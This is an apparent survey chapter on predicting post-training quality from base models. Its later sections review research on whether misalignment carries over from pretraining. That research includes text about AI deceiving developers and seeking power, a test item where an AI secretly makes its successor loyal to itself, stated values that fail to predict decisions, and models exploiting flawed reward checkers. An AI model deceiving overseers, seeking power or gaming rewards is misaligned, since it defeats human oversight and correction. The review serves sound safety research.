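More pretraining doesn't necessarily make RL easier. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, for some distribution of problems, any pretraining method with fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) labeled examples leaves Q(ε) no higher than guessing would. With more examples, a suitable form of next-token training reduces the error to about ε without RL. In this worst case, a base model that is good enough for RL has little left to gain from it.

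### What process rewards change

A process reward checks the response as the model writes it. If the lock confirmed each correct digit, a person could open it in at most 200 tries. Likewise, in the theorem, a checker confirms each token, so the number of checks grows with H × k instead of k^H.

With token-by-token checks, the base model only has to give each correct next token a reasonable probability. If it gives 0.5 to each of 20 correct tokens, the full response has a probability of about one in a million, but finding it with these checks takes only about two tries per token, or 40 in all.

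In a simulation with 128-token responses, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu picked out four kinds of problems on which the base model's probability of success was below one in a trillion. Training with outcome rewards made no progress on them in 4,000 steps, while training with process rewards did. Similarly, on a single AIME problem, Clay and colleagues used partial credit to train a model that had barely learned from outcome rewards. In both cases, the researchers knew the solution well enough to judge the intermediate steps.

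In the same paper's test on MATH-500, with 64 samples per problem, Alibaba's post-trained Qwen3-8B generally did better than Qwen3-8B-Base, but both had an estimated success rate of zero on their worst problems. These zeros are weak evidence for a barrier, since a model with a true success rate of 1% on a problem would fail all 64 attempts about half the time.

### Where practice breaks the assumptions

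| Result | Main assumptions | How real RL differs |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage determines best-of-N success | Fixed model, independent samples, accurate reward; failure only for some rewards | The model changes as it learns |
| Next-token training improves coverage | A model in the class matches the data exactly, training finds the best fit, and prompts keep the same distribution | Pretraining text is far more varied than RL prompts, and training doesn't find an exact best fit |
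| REINFORCE can lose coverage | One prompt, a separate score for each answer, exact gradients, specially chosen rewards | Problems share parameters, gradients are noisy, and rewards are often 0/1 |
| RL succeeds where α is high enough | Fixed features, a margin, one correct response, accurate checks, random new problems | RL usually changes the features too, repeats problems and accepts many responses |
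| Outcome rewards can need exponentially many checks | The same model class, with features and problems chosen to be hard | Developers choose the problems, and many are related |
| Pretraining can't avoid this barrier | Few labeled examples, drawn from a worst-case distribution | Pretraining also teaches skills from other subjects |
| Process rewards avoid exponential cost | The same model class and an accurate check after every token | Judges usually assess longer steps and make mistakes |

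The exponential bound in H assumes one correct response, so it is much too pessimistic for problems with many valid solutions. A model might answer 24 to the divisor problem half the time, yet give any particular 200-token solution a probability below one in a trillion, because it could word every sentence differently. Chen and colleagues note that when only the final answer counts, coverage of that answer is enough.

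Curricula can also change the outcome. The barrier theorem assumes that problems are drawn at random from one distribution, but developers can add easier problems that raise the model's chance of solving the harder ones. Problems of intermediate length had this effect in Zhang and colleagues' work on synthetic arithmetic.

This depends on generalization between problems. The linear model allows some generalization, since all problems share the same weights. But the proof of a lower bound can use problems whose features point in unrelated directions, so that solving one doesn't help with another. Real mathematics problems share methods, and RL can also change the features, which the theorem doesn't allow.

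Long training can't overcome a truly exponential barrier, because no training run can make 10²⁰ guesses, but it can help with problems that only look impossible in a small test.

### Why a worst-case bound isn't a forecast

The lower bound means that, for certain base models and features, every learner has some set of problems on which it needs this many checks. The bound doesn't show how common such problems are in mathematics or programming. To forecast an RL run, a developer would need to know how the model's success rates are distributed across the actual problems and how much learning one problem helps with another.

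The second point matters a lot for Model B's ten hard problems. If training on the other 90 had no effect on them, B would stay near 90% for any realistic budget. If it raised the probability of success on the ten from 0.0000004 to 0.01, about 8% of groups of eight would contain a right answer, and ordinary RL could continue from there. The theorems allow both outcomes. Developers can find out which occurs by training the model on related problems and repeatedly testing it on the hard ones.

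## Predicting post-trained quality from the base model

Post-training takes a lot of compute and engineering work, and developers have to choose a base model before it begins. Kang and colleagues' indicators, such as held-out loss and pass@64, are useful only after SFT. Several teams have therefore looked for tests that work on the base model itself.

Ordinary benchmark scores can mislead because a base model may be able to do more than it can show in the required format. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, ran six base models as coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. Five of them solved nothing, although their post-trained versions solve between 39% and 81% of the tasks. The sixth, Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, solved 20.2%, but its post-trained version ranks only fourth of the six. They think this base model scored higher because it was more familiar with how agents format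 their actions.

Simpler tests such as HumanEval and MBPP, in which the model writes single short functions, avoid the format problem but may measure the wrong ability. Across ten base models, the rank correlation with SWE-bench Verified scores after post-training was 0.09 for MBPP and −0.39 for HumanEval, so models with better HumanEval scores tended to become slightly worse agents. MBPP scores also varied less, from 67% to 86%, than the SWE-bench Verified scores, which ranged from 39% to 81%.

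### Perplexity and models of the same size

Developers often track perplexity during pretraining. It equals e raised to the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Larger models usually have lower perplexity and do better after fine-tuning. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, asked whether perplexity also works for models of equal size. (This is a different team from the Zeng and colleagues who wrote *SimpleRL-Zoo*.)

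The researchers took a 1B model and trained it on another 100 billion tokens in 50 different ways, varying the training objective, the mixture of sources and the filtering. They then fine-tuned all 50 versions on three kinds of tasks. The 50 versions form 1,225 pairs, and for each pair the researchers checked whether an indicator correctly predicted which model would score higher after SFT. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

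| Indicator measured before SFT | Commonsense reasoning | Questions with retrieved documents | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token perplexity | 33.2% | 38.0% | 35.4% |
| Perplexity on hidden passages | 70.3% | 62.2% | 60.9% |
| Few-shot score, commonsense reasoning | 57.3% | 56.9% | 52.5% |
| Few-shot score, retrieved documents | 69.6% | 76.6% | 70.4% |
| Few-shot score, from memory | 43.7% | 44.7% | 46.7% |
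| Average of all five | 62.2% | 59.8% | 56.4% |

The columns are the tasks used for SFT. A few-shot score is the base model's accuracy with one or five worked examples in the prompt. For the second row, the team hid short passages of text and measured how well the model filled them in.

Next-token perplexity did worse than guessing, since the model with the worse perplexity was better after SFT in about two thirds of the pairs. This is probably because some versions had trained on filling in hidden passages instead of predicting the next token, which can help with later fine-tuning while making next-token prediction worse. This result is compatible with Shen and colleagues' finding that lower pretraining loss leads to better results, because their models all had the same training objective.

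The few-shot test that best predicted results after SFT was sometimes from a different task. Few-shot question answering with retrieved documents predicted results fairly well for all three kinds of SFT. Few-shot question answering from memory predicted them slightly worse than guessing, even for SFT on that same task.

Zeng and colleagues also trained a classifier to combine the five indicators. They trained it on pairs among 30 of the models and tested it on pairs among the other 20, repeating this over 20 random splits. The classifier was right 73% to 75% of the time, compared with 68% to 72% for the best single indicator on the same splits. The team suspects that it learned to treat low perplexity as a bad sign. That would help with these 50 models but could fail on a set of models all trained on next-token prediction. A developer would also have to fine-tune dozens of models to build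 such a classifier.

The classifier's accuracy depended mostly on the size of the gap between the two models after SFT. It was right about half the time, no better than guessing, for the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, and about 90% of the time for the fifth with the largest. It was therefore more useful for making a shortlist than for picking the best model, which was always among the seven or eight it ranked highest.

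### Recognizing a better response

A base model that can't write a good answer to a medical question may still be able to recognize one. In *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a test on this idea called RuDE (Rubric-based Discriminative Evaluation). It uses open-ended questions from four benchmarks covering medical advice, law and finance, complex instructions, and creative writing. Each question comes with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response.

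A language model wrote one response that met every criterion and a second, of about the same length, that failed one to five chosen criteria and met the rest. In a medical example, the worse response might leave out when to seek emergency care. Another language model checked both responses and sent them back for correction until each met or failed the criteria as intended. In a sample of 100 cases, human reviewers agreed with the resulting labels 92% of the time.

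The base model is given two solved comparisons and then must choose the better response in a new pair. The full test has 28,683 pairs. Choosing correctly is much harder when the responses differ less. On complex instructions, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose correctly 93.1% of the time when the worse response failed five criteria and 70.1% when it failed only one.

Li and colleagues tested 16 base models and found correlations of about 0.9 between their results and the released instruction-tuned versions' scores on the original benchmarks. Scores on MMLU and similar knowledge tests correlated only weakly with results on the medical benchmark.

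The high correlations are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear. The models ranged from 4 billion to about a trillion parameters, and larger ones tend to do better on both tests, so size alone could explain part of the correlation. RuDE also uses questions and criteria from the same benchmarks that provide the final scores, so its predictions may be less accurate for other tasks.

Some base models also seem to have had trouble with RuDE's format. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.4% and Gemma3-4B 45.4%, both below the 50% expected from guessing. With thousands of pairs, this is unlikely to be bad luck. The texts averaged more than 11,000 tokens, so the models may often have failed to give a readable choice.

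Li's team then ran the same RL on three base models for 200 steps, with rewards based on the medical rubrics. Qwen2.5-14B had scored 63.6% on the medical part of RuDE, Qwen3-4B 53.9% and Qwen2.5-7B 40.7%. They ranked in the same order after RL. The result for Qwen3-4B is the most useful, because ranking the models by size would have put it below Qwen2.5-7B. But with only three models, a random ranking would be right one time in six.

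### Testing a coding agent at the step that matters

For coding agents, Yu and colleagues give the base model a nearly solved task and test it on the step that completes the solution. They begin with a record of a strong agent that solved the task. They replay its changes and use the project's tests to find the first step at which the code works:

$$T^*=\min\{T\in C:\ V(P_{\le T})=1\}$$

Here C is the set of steps that change code, P_{≤T} is the combined effect of all changes up to step T, and V is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent reads files for six steps, makes an edit at step 7 that doesn't fix the problem, and makes another at step 9 that does. T*, which the team calls the decisive step, is then 9. The base model sees everything before step 9, and the team tests it in three ways:

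- **Decisive-Action BPB** measures how probable the base model finds the agent's action at that step.
- **Patch MCQ** asks the base model to pick this action out of four. The other three are actions by other models that failed the tests.
- **Prefix-conditioned pass@K** lets the base model continue from that point for up to three steps. It counts a success if any of K attempts passes the tests.

BPB stands for bits per byte:

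$$\mathrm{BPB}=-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j\in S}\log_2 p(t_j\mid t_{<j})$$

S is the set of tokens in the action, p(t_j | t_{<j}) is the base model's probability for token t_j given everything before it, and |B| is the action's length in bytes. A 200-byte action with a probability of one in a million scores about 20 bits, or 0.10 bits per byte. A lower score is better. The team divides by bytes because different models use different tokenizers. Measuring the probability of a good action follows from the theory of coverage.

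The next table shows rank correlations with post-trained scores across ten base models. The agent records for the three new tests came from DeepSWE, a separate benchmark. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of command-line tasks.

| Test of the base model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, writing short functions | −0.394 | −0.571 |
| MBPP, writing short functions | 0.091 | 0.036 |
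| CRUXEval-O, predicting a program's output | 0.758 | 0.523 |
| RepoBench, completing code across files | 0.830 | 0.505 |
| Decisive-Action BPB | 0.964 | 0.833 |
| Patch MCQ | 0.867 | 0.796 |
| Prefix-conditioned pass@32 | 0.951 | 0.930 |

When the team averaged BPB over all the agent's steps, the correlation with SWE-bench Verified fell from 0.964 to 0.915. Leaving out the symbols that format a tool call improved the correlation.

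But a high correlation across ten models doesn't prove that a test measures coding ability. These models differ so much in general ability that many unrelated tests can rank them in nearly the right order. Yu's team also ran APTBench, an older set of multiple-choice and completion questions based on agent records. In their audit, 43.2% of its software multiple-choice questions had a wrong answer key or more than one right answer. APTBench's average software score still correlated at 0.879 with SWE-bench Verified, slightly above Patch MCQ. Another APTBench measure, which scores word overlap between a model's text and a reference action in Chinese-language web research, reached 0.988, higher than any of the three new tests in the table.

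Some format problems also remained. The team had to write the opening symbols of each action to get usable actions from base models. In a trial on eight tasks, this raised the share of readable actions from 27% to 50%. Technical faults can also make a model look weak. One base model scored zero while the server was overloaded and 34.7% when the team ran it again.

### The same SFT for three models

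The ten post-trained models came from different companies with different recipes. To remove this difference, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three of the base models on the same 16.8 billion tokens. The last three columns show the base models' test results, this time using agent records from the SWE-Pro benchmark.

| Base model | SWE-bench Verified after the same SFT | Released version | BPB | Patch MCQ | Pass@32 |
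|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 28.5 | 38.8 | 0.149 | 33.4 | 13.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 53.1 | 60.5 | 0.100 | 34.4 | 34.6 |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 61.2 | 69.2 | 0.092 | 36.2 | 46.9 |

All three tests put the models in the right order. But with agent records from DeepSWE, BPB and Patch MCQ each swapped two models, which lowered their rank correlations to 0.5. Patch MCQ was also less reliable with the SWE-Pro records than this table suggests, since its rank correlation across all ten models was only 0.61.

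The two Nemotron models ended almost 25 points apart, and even the smaller gap, between Nemotron-3-Super and Qwen, was 8 points. The experiment therefore supports using the tests to choose between clearly different models, but it didn't try them on models that ended close together.

### Running base models as agents

*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ASAP, a method for running base models on nearly the whole task. ASAP presents the work as a text document that the model continues. The document starts with three steps taken by an instruction-tuned model, which show the format and often some relevant files but not the solution. If the base model repeats an action or tries to submit without changing any code, it gets one short hint.

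With this setup, six base models solved between 7% and 38% of SWE-bench Verified. On a sample of 100 tasks, Qwen3.5-35B solved 33% when the document combined ordinary headings with tags around each command, but only 4% when everything had to be in JSON. Removing the three opening steps lowered its score from 33% to 24%. A near-zero score in a standard agent setup can therefore be a very poor measure of the base model's ability.

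To check whether ASAP's ranking survives post-training, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned four of the models on the same 70,000 examples.

| Model | Base model with ASAP | After SFT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B | 7.1% | 18.7% | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.4% | 19.6% | 12.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9% | 24.6% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.2% | 37.5% | 3.2 |

The models rank in the same order before and after SFT, which gives a rank correlation of 1.0. But the two weakest models were only about one task in 500 apart before SFT. With OpenHands, the other agent program the team tried, Gemma4-26B scored higher than Qwen3-30B, which would have lowered the correlation to 0.8. The team treats the result only as a consistency check.

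The ASAP scores also didn't predict which model would gain the most. The two weakest models gained about 12 points and the two strongest about 3, probably because SFT taught the weaker ones a way of working that the stronger ones already had. Developers can use such a ranking to look for the best final model, but not to estimate how much post-training will add.

Qin's team also used ASAP on nine checkpoints from the pretraining of their 30B model. During the last third of one stage, the ASAP score rose by 4.35 points, while the average of their usual benchmarks rose by only 0.09. But they didn't post-train these checkpoints, so the result shows that ASAP is sensitive to changes during pretraining, but not that those changes last through post-training.

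### Checkpoints from one training run

*No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI on pretraining a 30B model, provides that missing comparison. The developers fine-tuned 23 checkpoints on 6.3 billion tokens of mathematics, science, code and instructions. They made two passes over this data for the 13 earlier checkpoints and one pass for the 10 later ones, so they ranked the two groups separately. The rank correlation between scores before and after fine-tuning was 0.796 in the earlier group and 0.438 in the later one.

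The table shows the six checkpoints in the earlier group with the highest scores before SFT, in the order in which training reached them.

| Training step | Rank before SFT | Rank after SFT | Score before SFT | Score after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123,000 | 3 | 6 | 60.96 | 65.34 |
| 138,000 | 4 | tied for 4 | 60.94 | 65.98 |
| 159,000 | 1 | 3 | 61.41 | 66.22 |
| 180,000 | 2 | tied for 4 | 61.31 | 65.98 |
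| 195,000 | 5 | 2 | 60.92 | 66.61 |
| 210,000 | 6 | 1 | 60.76 | 66.83 |

The checkpoint that ranked first before SFT fell to third, and the one that ranked sixth rose to first. These two differed by only 0.65 points before SFT and 0.61 after. The developers ran SFT once per checkpoint, so they couldn't measure how much the scores vary by chance, and they advise caution about small differences.

Their other results suggest that 0.61 points is within the noise. After SFT, the checkpoint from step 102,000 scored about 0.9 points lower than the checkpoints from 6,000 steps before and after it. The model probably didn't get worse and then recover that quickly, so even this larger gap was probably due to chance.

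The longer trend is much more convincing. Between steps 123,000 and 210,000, the base score stayed near 61 while the score after SFT rose by 1.5 points. From step 243,000 to 345,000, the score after SFT rose by 2.4 points while the base score again hardly moved. In both groups of checkpoints, the number of training steps has a rank correlation of about 0.96 with the score after SFT, so in this run it was a better guide than the benchmark average. Someone who watched only the base scores might have stopped training too early.

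The two averages also cover different benchmarks, 22 before SFT and 13 after, so some of the disagreement may come from the choice of tests rather than from hidden ability in the later checkpoints.

The developers propose two further measurements. One is to test the base model with several prompts and answer formats and keep its best score, which reduces the risk of mistaking a format problem for a lack of ability. The other is a learning curve. They fine-tune a model, test it at several points along the way and fit a line:

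$$s(N)=b+k\log_{10}\frac{N}{N_0}$$

Here s(N) is the score after N steps of SFT, N₀ is the number of steps at the first test, b is the score at that point, and k is the gain from each tenfold increase in steps. Suppose one model has b = 40 and k = 5, and another has b = 30 and k = 15. The first starts ahead, but the second catches up at 10N₀ steps. To reach a score of 50, the first needs 100N₀ steps and the second about 22N₀. The prediction depends on the line staying straight, which becomes less certain the further a developer extends it.

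### Predicting single problems

Developers can't tell from an average score which problems post-training will fix. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) finds that gains on individual problems are shared across independent post-training runs and are specific to the base model. Since these gains aren't just due to chance in a single run, at least some of them should be predictable from the base model. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) bases its predictions on a model's component skills.

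### Why close models are hard to rank

Every predictor makes errors, and whether they matter depends on how far apart the models are. Suppose a predictor misses each model's final score by a typical amount σ, and its errors are independent and normally distributed. The chance that it ranks two models correctly is then

$$P(\text{correct})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where d is the true gap between their final scores and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ at 3 points, the same predictor looks excellent or nearly useless depending on the gap:

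| True gap in points | Chance of ranking the pair correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59% |
| 2 | 68% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 99% |

Yu and colleagues compared ten models, which form 45 pairs. In 38 of these pairs, the post-trained scores on SWE-bench Verified differ by more than 5 points. Prefix-conditioned pass@32, computed with agent records from DeepSWE, ranked 36 of those 38 pairs correctly and tied the other two. It misranked two of the seven closer pairs. Its correlation of 0.951 therefore comes mostly from pairs that are easy to rank, but a developer choosing between two late checkpoints has a pair that is hard to rank.

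Released models' scores also depend on the developer's post-training, not only on the base model. A company that builds a strong base model may also have better post-training data and more experience, which would make any test of base quality look more predictive than it is. The experiments with identical SFT avoid this problem, but they include only three or four models each. In *No Second Run*, the developers' model also kept its place under identical SFT, ahead of two other base models and behind Qwen3.5-35B. None of these experiments went on to RL, which can change the order again, as Kang and colleagues found.

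A sensible procedure is to drop the clearly weaker candidates using a test that takes little compute, then give each of the rest the same short post-training several times. If a score typically varies by 0.5 points from run to run, a developer needs about six runs per checkpoint for a gap of 0.6 points to be twice its standard error. Six runs on each of the two checkpoints that changed places in *No Second Run* would take about 150 billion tokens of SFT, a little over 1% of the 11.8 trillion tokens used for pretraining.

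## Whether values and misbehavior also carry over from pretraining

The studies so far concern how capable a base model can become. Developers also use post-training to teach a model to be helpful, tell the truth and refuse harmful requests. A base model's behavioral tendencies may survive this training, much as its reasoning habits do.

Pretraining text about AI is a particular worry. It includes science fiction about murderous computers and research papers on how an AI system might deceive its developers. Post-training teaches the model to act as an AI assistant, and if the model has learned that AI systems deceive people, it may deceive people too in this role. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against the intentions of the people responsible for the system.

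### Pretraining on different text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this hypothesis by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters and varying the text about AI. Each model trained on about 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of them in mid-training. There were four main versions:

- The unfiltered model trained on ordinary web text.
- For the filtered model, the team used a list of terms to find documents about AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, and replaced them with other documents.
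- A third model trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well.
- A fourth trained on the unfiltered text plus the same share of documents in which the AI system behaves badly.

To score the models, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on articles and a textbook about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers one good and one bad action. In one example, a model designing its own successor can make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which a model picks the bad action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the 2,671 questions based on articles, but not those in the 1,503 textbook questions.

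Every model then went through the same post-training: SFT on 2.15 million conversations, followed by training on about 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses. The post-training scores in the table were measured with a prompt that describes the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The first two score columns are for the article questions. The table also includes models that got the synthetic documents only in mid-training, or only in an extra billion tokens at the very end.

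| Text about AI | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Good behavior added throughout | 9.2% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| Good behavior added in mid-training | 6.0% | 13.8% | 13.3% |
| Good behavior added at the end | 0.9% | 9.4% | 8.7% |
| Bad behavior added throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
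| Bad behavior added in mid-training | 67.2% | 42.3% | 38.0% |
| Bad behavior added at the end | 73.5% | 42.6% | 38.1% |

After the same post-training, the model with good examples throughout chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The gap was about as large on the textbook questions, so the model had not just memorized the right choice for particular situations. The good examples lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points.

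Post-training changed the unfiltered model only slightly. With a prompt that described it only as an AI assistant, it chose the bad action 41.0% of the time, down from 44.7% before post-training. Tice and colleagues point out that the safety examples in their post-training data were mostly about users asking for dangerous or toxic material. The test questions were about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. The experiment shows that tendencies can survive post-training that hardly addresses them. Training aimed at the same behaviors might have reduced them more.

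### Why models don't simply become what they read

Models don't seem to simply adopt the behavior described in their training text. More text about misbehaving AI made the base models worse, at least on the article questions. But after post-training, the model trained on such text throughout pretraining chose the bad action less often than the unfiltered model (20.9% against 33.5%). Only the models that got this text late did worse than the unfiltered one.

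Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. The idea is that a model that has read many accounts of AI deception has a clear representation of it, which later training can attach to "what the assistant doesn't do." This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the model that saw bad examples throughout training also saw more of them, about 5.5 billion tokens compared with about 0.5 billion for the models that saw them only late. The team also trained each version only once, because a full run cost about $35,000. In addition, the model with bad examples throughout became much less misaligned early in mid-training, even though the share of bad examples stayed the same, and the team has no explanation for this.

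Other results count against the simple account. Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. Rewriting old novels to include a kind AI character, such as a steadfast companion for Huckleberry Finn, helped far less than adding documents about high-stakes choices. One possible reason is that most of a novel is about something other than the AI. Another is that the documents about high-stakes choices closely matched the situations in the test.

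The results fit better with the view that pretraining supplies possible behaviors and post-training selects among them, just as RL selected among solution formats in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. On that view, a base model's misalignment score may not predict its score after post-training well. The base model with bad examples throughout scored 6 points worse than the unfiltered one, but 13 points better after post-training.

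### What the multiple-choice score measures

The questions have two options, and the team presented each one in both orders, so a model that guesses or always picks the first option scores 50%. The unfiltered base model scored 45%, close to this level, and had the strongest bias toward one position. Its score may therefore partly reflect confusion rather than a leaning toward bad behavior. The same may be true of the base model with bad examples throughout, which scored 51%. The scores of 67% and 74% for the models that got bad examples late are much clearer evidence of a harmful tendency.

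Some of the improvement from good examples could likewise come from learning to tell the two options apart. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, chose the bad action in fewer than 1% of cases when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and in 99% when told to answer as a misaligned AI. This confirms that a capable model can tell which answers are intended. It also shows that such a model can easily give either set of answers on request, whatever it would do on a real task.

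Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, which is known to cause harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The models then chose the bad action much more often, which is some independent evidence that the score tracks misalignment. But choosing once between two described actions is very different from acting as an agent over many steps, with tools and something to gain. The team says its models were too weak to be tested that way.

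The 9% is less impressive when compared with other released models. OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-3 7B, which weren't trained on the synthetic documents, scored 7.7% and 13.3% with the same prompt, so a model can score this low without special text about AI. The cause of their low scores is unclear, because they differ from the team's models in both pretraining and post-training.

### Labeling, removing and timing unwanted text

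The earlier paper *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) compared five pretraining objectives that use a reward model, a network that scores text according to human preferences. Conditional training, which labels passages as good or bad and later asks the model for text with the good label, was the best overall. It kept most of the model's general ability while producing fewer unwanted outputs. However, filtering out the bad text gave a better score on HumanEval, and unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of bad text, resisted attempts to provoke toxic output better than conditional training did.

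Conditional training keeps the bad examples but marks them as bad. Many of Tice and colleagues' good examples are similar, in that they show an AI system considering a harmful action before rejecting it. Both results suggest that a model can benefit from reading about bad behavior if the text makes clear that it is bad.

Filtering may still be the right choice for dangerous knowledge. A model can be taught to refuse to use knowledge it has, but someone may later undo that training. If the model never learned the material, later fine-tuning can't uncover it, although new training could still teach it. Tice and colleagues cite work by O'Brien and colleagues (2025), among others, in which rigorous filtering of pretraining data left models deeply ignorant of the targeted technical subjects.

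The best time to add safety data is unclear. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied when safety data was introduced, then fine-tuned the models on harmless data. With ordinary sampling, models stayed safest when the safety data started 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. With SafeBeam, a method that searches for safer continuations as the model writes, introducing safety data at the beginning worked best. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding good examples throughout or only at the end gave almost the same result after post-training, while adding them in mid-training did somewhat worse.

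### Whether fine-tuned models drift back

Even if post-training changes a model's behavior, later training may bring the old behavior back. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) calls this tendency elasticity and compares it to a spring. In its theory, which treats training as data compression, the pretraining data affects the model much more than the post-training data because there is far more of it.

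To test the idea, the researchers saved checkpoints during fine-tuning, then trained later checkpoints back toward earlier ones and earlier checkpoints forward toward later ones. Training backward gave a lower training loss for every model and dataset they tried. This is indirect evidence about behavior, since the two directions also used different target texts.

They also predict that a more thoroughly aligned model will revert faster when someone trains it in the opposite direction. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes supporting experiments in which models fine-tuned on more good examples behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when fine-tuned on bad ones.

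Tice and colleagues found no such return when they trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The misalignment scores stayed near their post-training levels. The two findings are compatible, because the extra data didn't train against the models' existing behavior, and part of it repeated questions from their earlier training. When the team fine-tuned the models on harmful advice, all four main versions became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. Good examples in pretraining changed the models' default behavior but didn't protect it from harmful training.

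In a smaller experiment, harmless training removed most of the effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to show concern for animals, using either about 2,500 documents or a similar number of question-answer pairs. Another language model then scored the models' written answers to 26 questions.

| Further training on unrelated instructions | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
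|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents started with a large advantage, partly because they gave the model about 27 times as many relevant tokens. After training on 5,000 unrelated examples, the advantage had disappeared. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that their result differs from Tice and colleagues' because they started from an instruction-tuned model. But SFT also greatly reduced the effect when they started from the base model. The amount of text is another possible explanation, since Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents contained about a thousandth as many tokens as the good examples Tice and colleagues spread through pretraining.

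*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested whether a model's cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgment that psychologists study in people, come from pretraining or fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned two base models, each on the instruction data developed for the other. They then measured 32 biases and checked whether the results grouped by base model or by instruction data. They trace the biases mainly to pretraining. Researchers could use the same swap to study which stage honesty or deception comes from.

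### When a few examples override the earlier training

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) measured conduct more directly by having models assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. The model can follow the Charter, a set of rules that ignores price, or pick the cheapest crew. The team mid-trained one version of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who minimize cost.

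They then fine-tuned both on 8,192 decisions for which the two motives lead to the same crew, so the training taught the task without favoring either motive. In test cases where the motives conflict, the first version followed the Charter 90% of the time and the second picked the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Earlier training can therefore determine how a model behaves in situations that later training doesn't cover.

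The effect was fragile. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples with decisions that favored the opposite motive cut Charter choices in the first version from 90% to 13%, and cheapest-crew choices in the second from 92% to 46%. The documents contained thousands of times as many tokens as these 164 examples, but the examples were the only part of the fine-tuning data that distinguished the two motives. The Charter may have been easier to override because it has several rules, while choosing the cheapest crew takes only one comparison.

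In ordinary conversation, the model that had stopped following the Charter was almost indistinguishable from the one that still followed it. Both could describe the rules, and both gave answers that favored the rules over profit. This is the clearest evidence here that a model's answers about its values can fail to predict its decisions, and it is a reason for caution about Tice and colleagues' scores, which come from asking models what they would do.

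Describing a rule didn't reliably make the models follow it. In another test, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the Charter's seven clauses. Mid-training on the whole Charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two clauses without showing anyone apply them.

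Switching from SFT to RL also weakened the effect. In a newer Gemma model, mid-training on the Charter raised the rate of Charter choices by 34 points with SFT, but by only 8 with GRPO when the model answered without written reasoning. Acting on either motive earned the full reward in these training examples, so the reward did not favor the Charter, and RL may have strengthened the rule that was easier to apply. When the model reasoned in writing, it often considered the Charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

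The invented setting is simple, and the team ran most versions only once. Large developers have also reported conflicting results. According to Baines and colleagues, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that training on documents about the company's principles for its models improved the models' behavior in agent tests, and that the effects could last through RL. Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found that the effects of similar mid-training tended to disappear during training on reasoning.

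### Differences in learning to exploit a reward

RL can also create misbehavior when the reward has a flaw. As with mathematics, RL can only strengthen what the base model already does at least occasionally, in this case an exploit. Gupta and Joshi conclude in their survey that whether a model finds an exploit depends on this starting tendency and on the kind of flaw. They cite a controlled study by Egashira and colleagues (2026), who built flaws into a checker for arithmetic problems. The damage depended on how often the model's responses already had the feature that triggered the undeserved reward, and on how much reward that feature brought. Accuracy was 85.6% with a correct checker, fell to 0.6% with one flaw, and leveled off at 64.3% with another.

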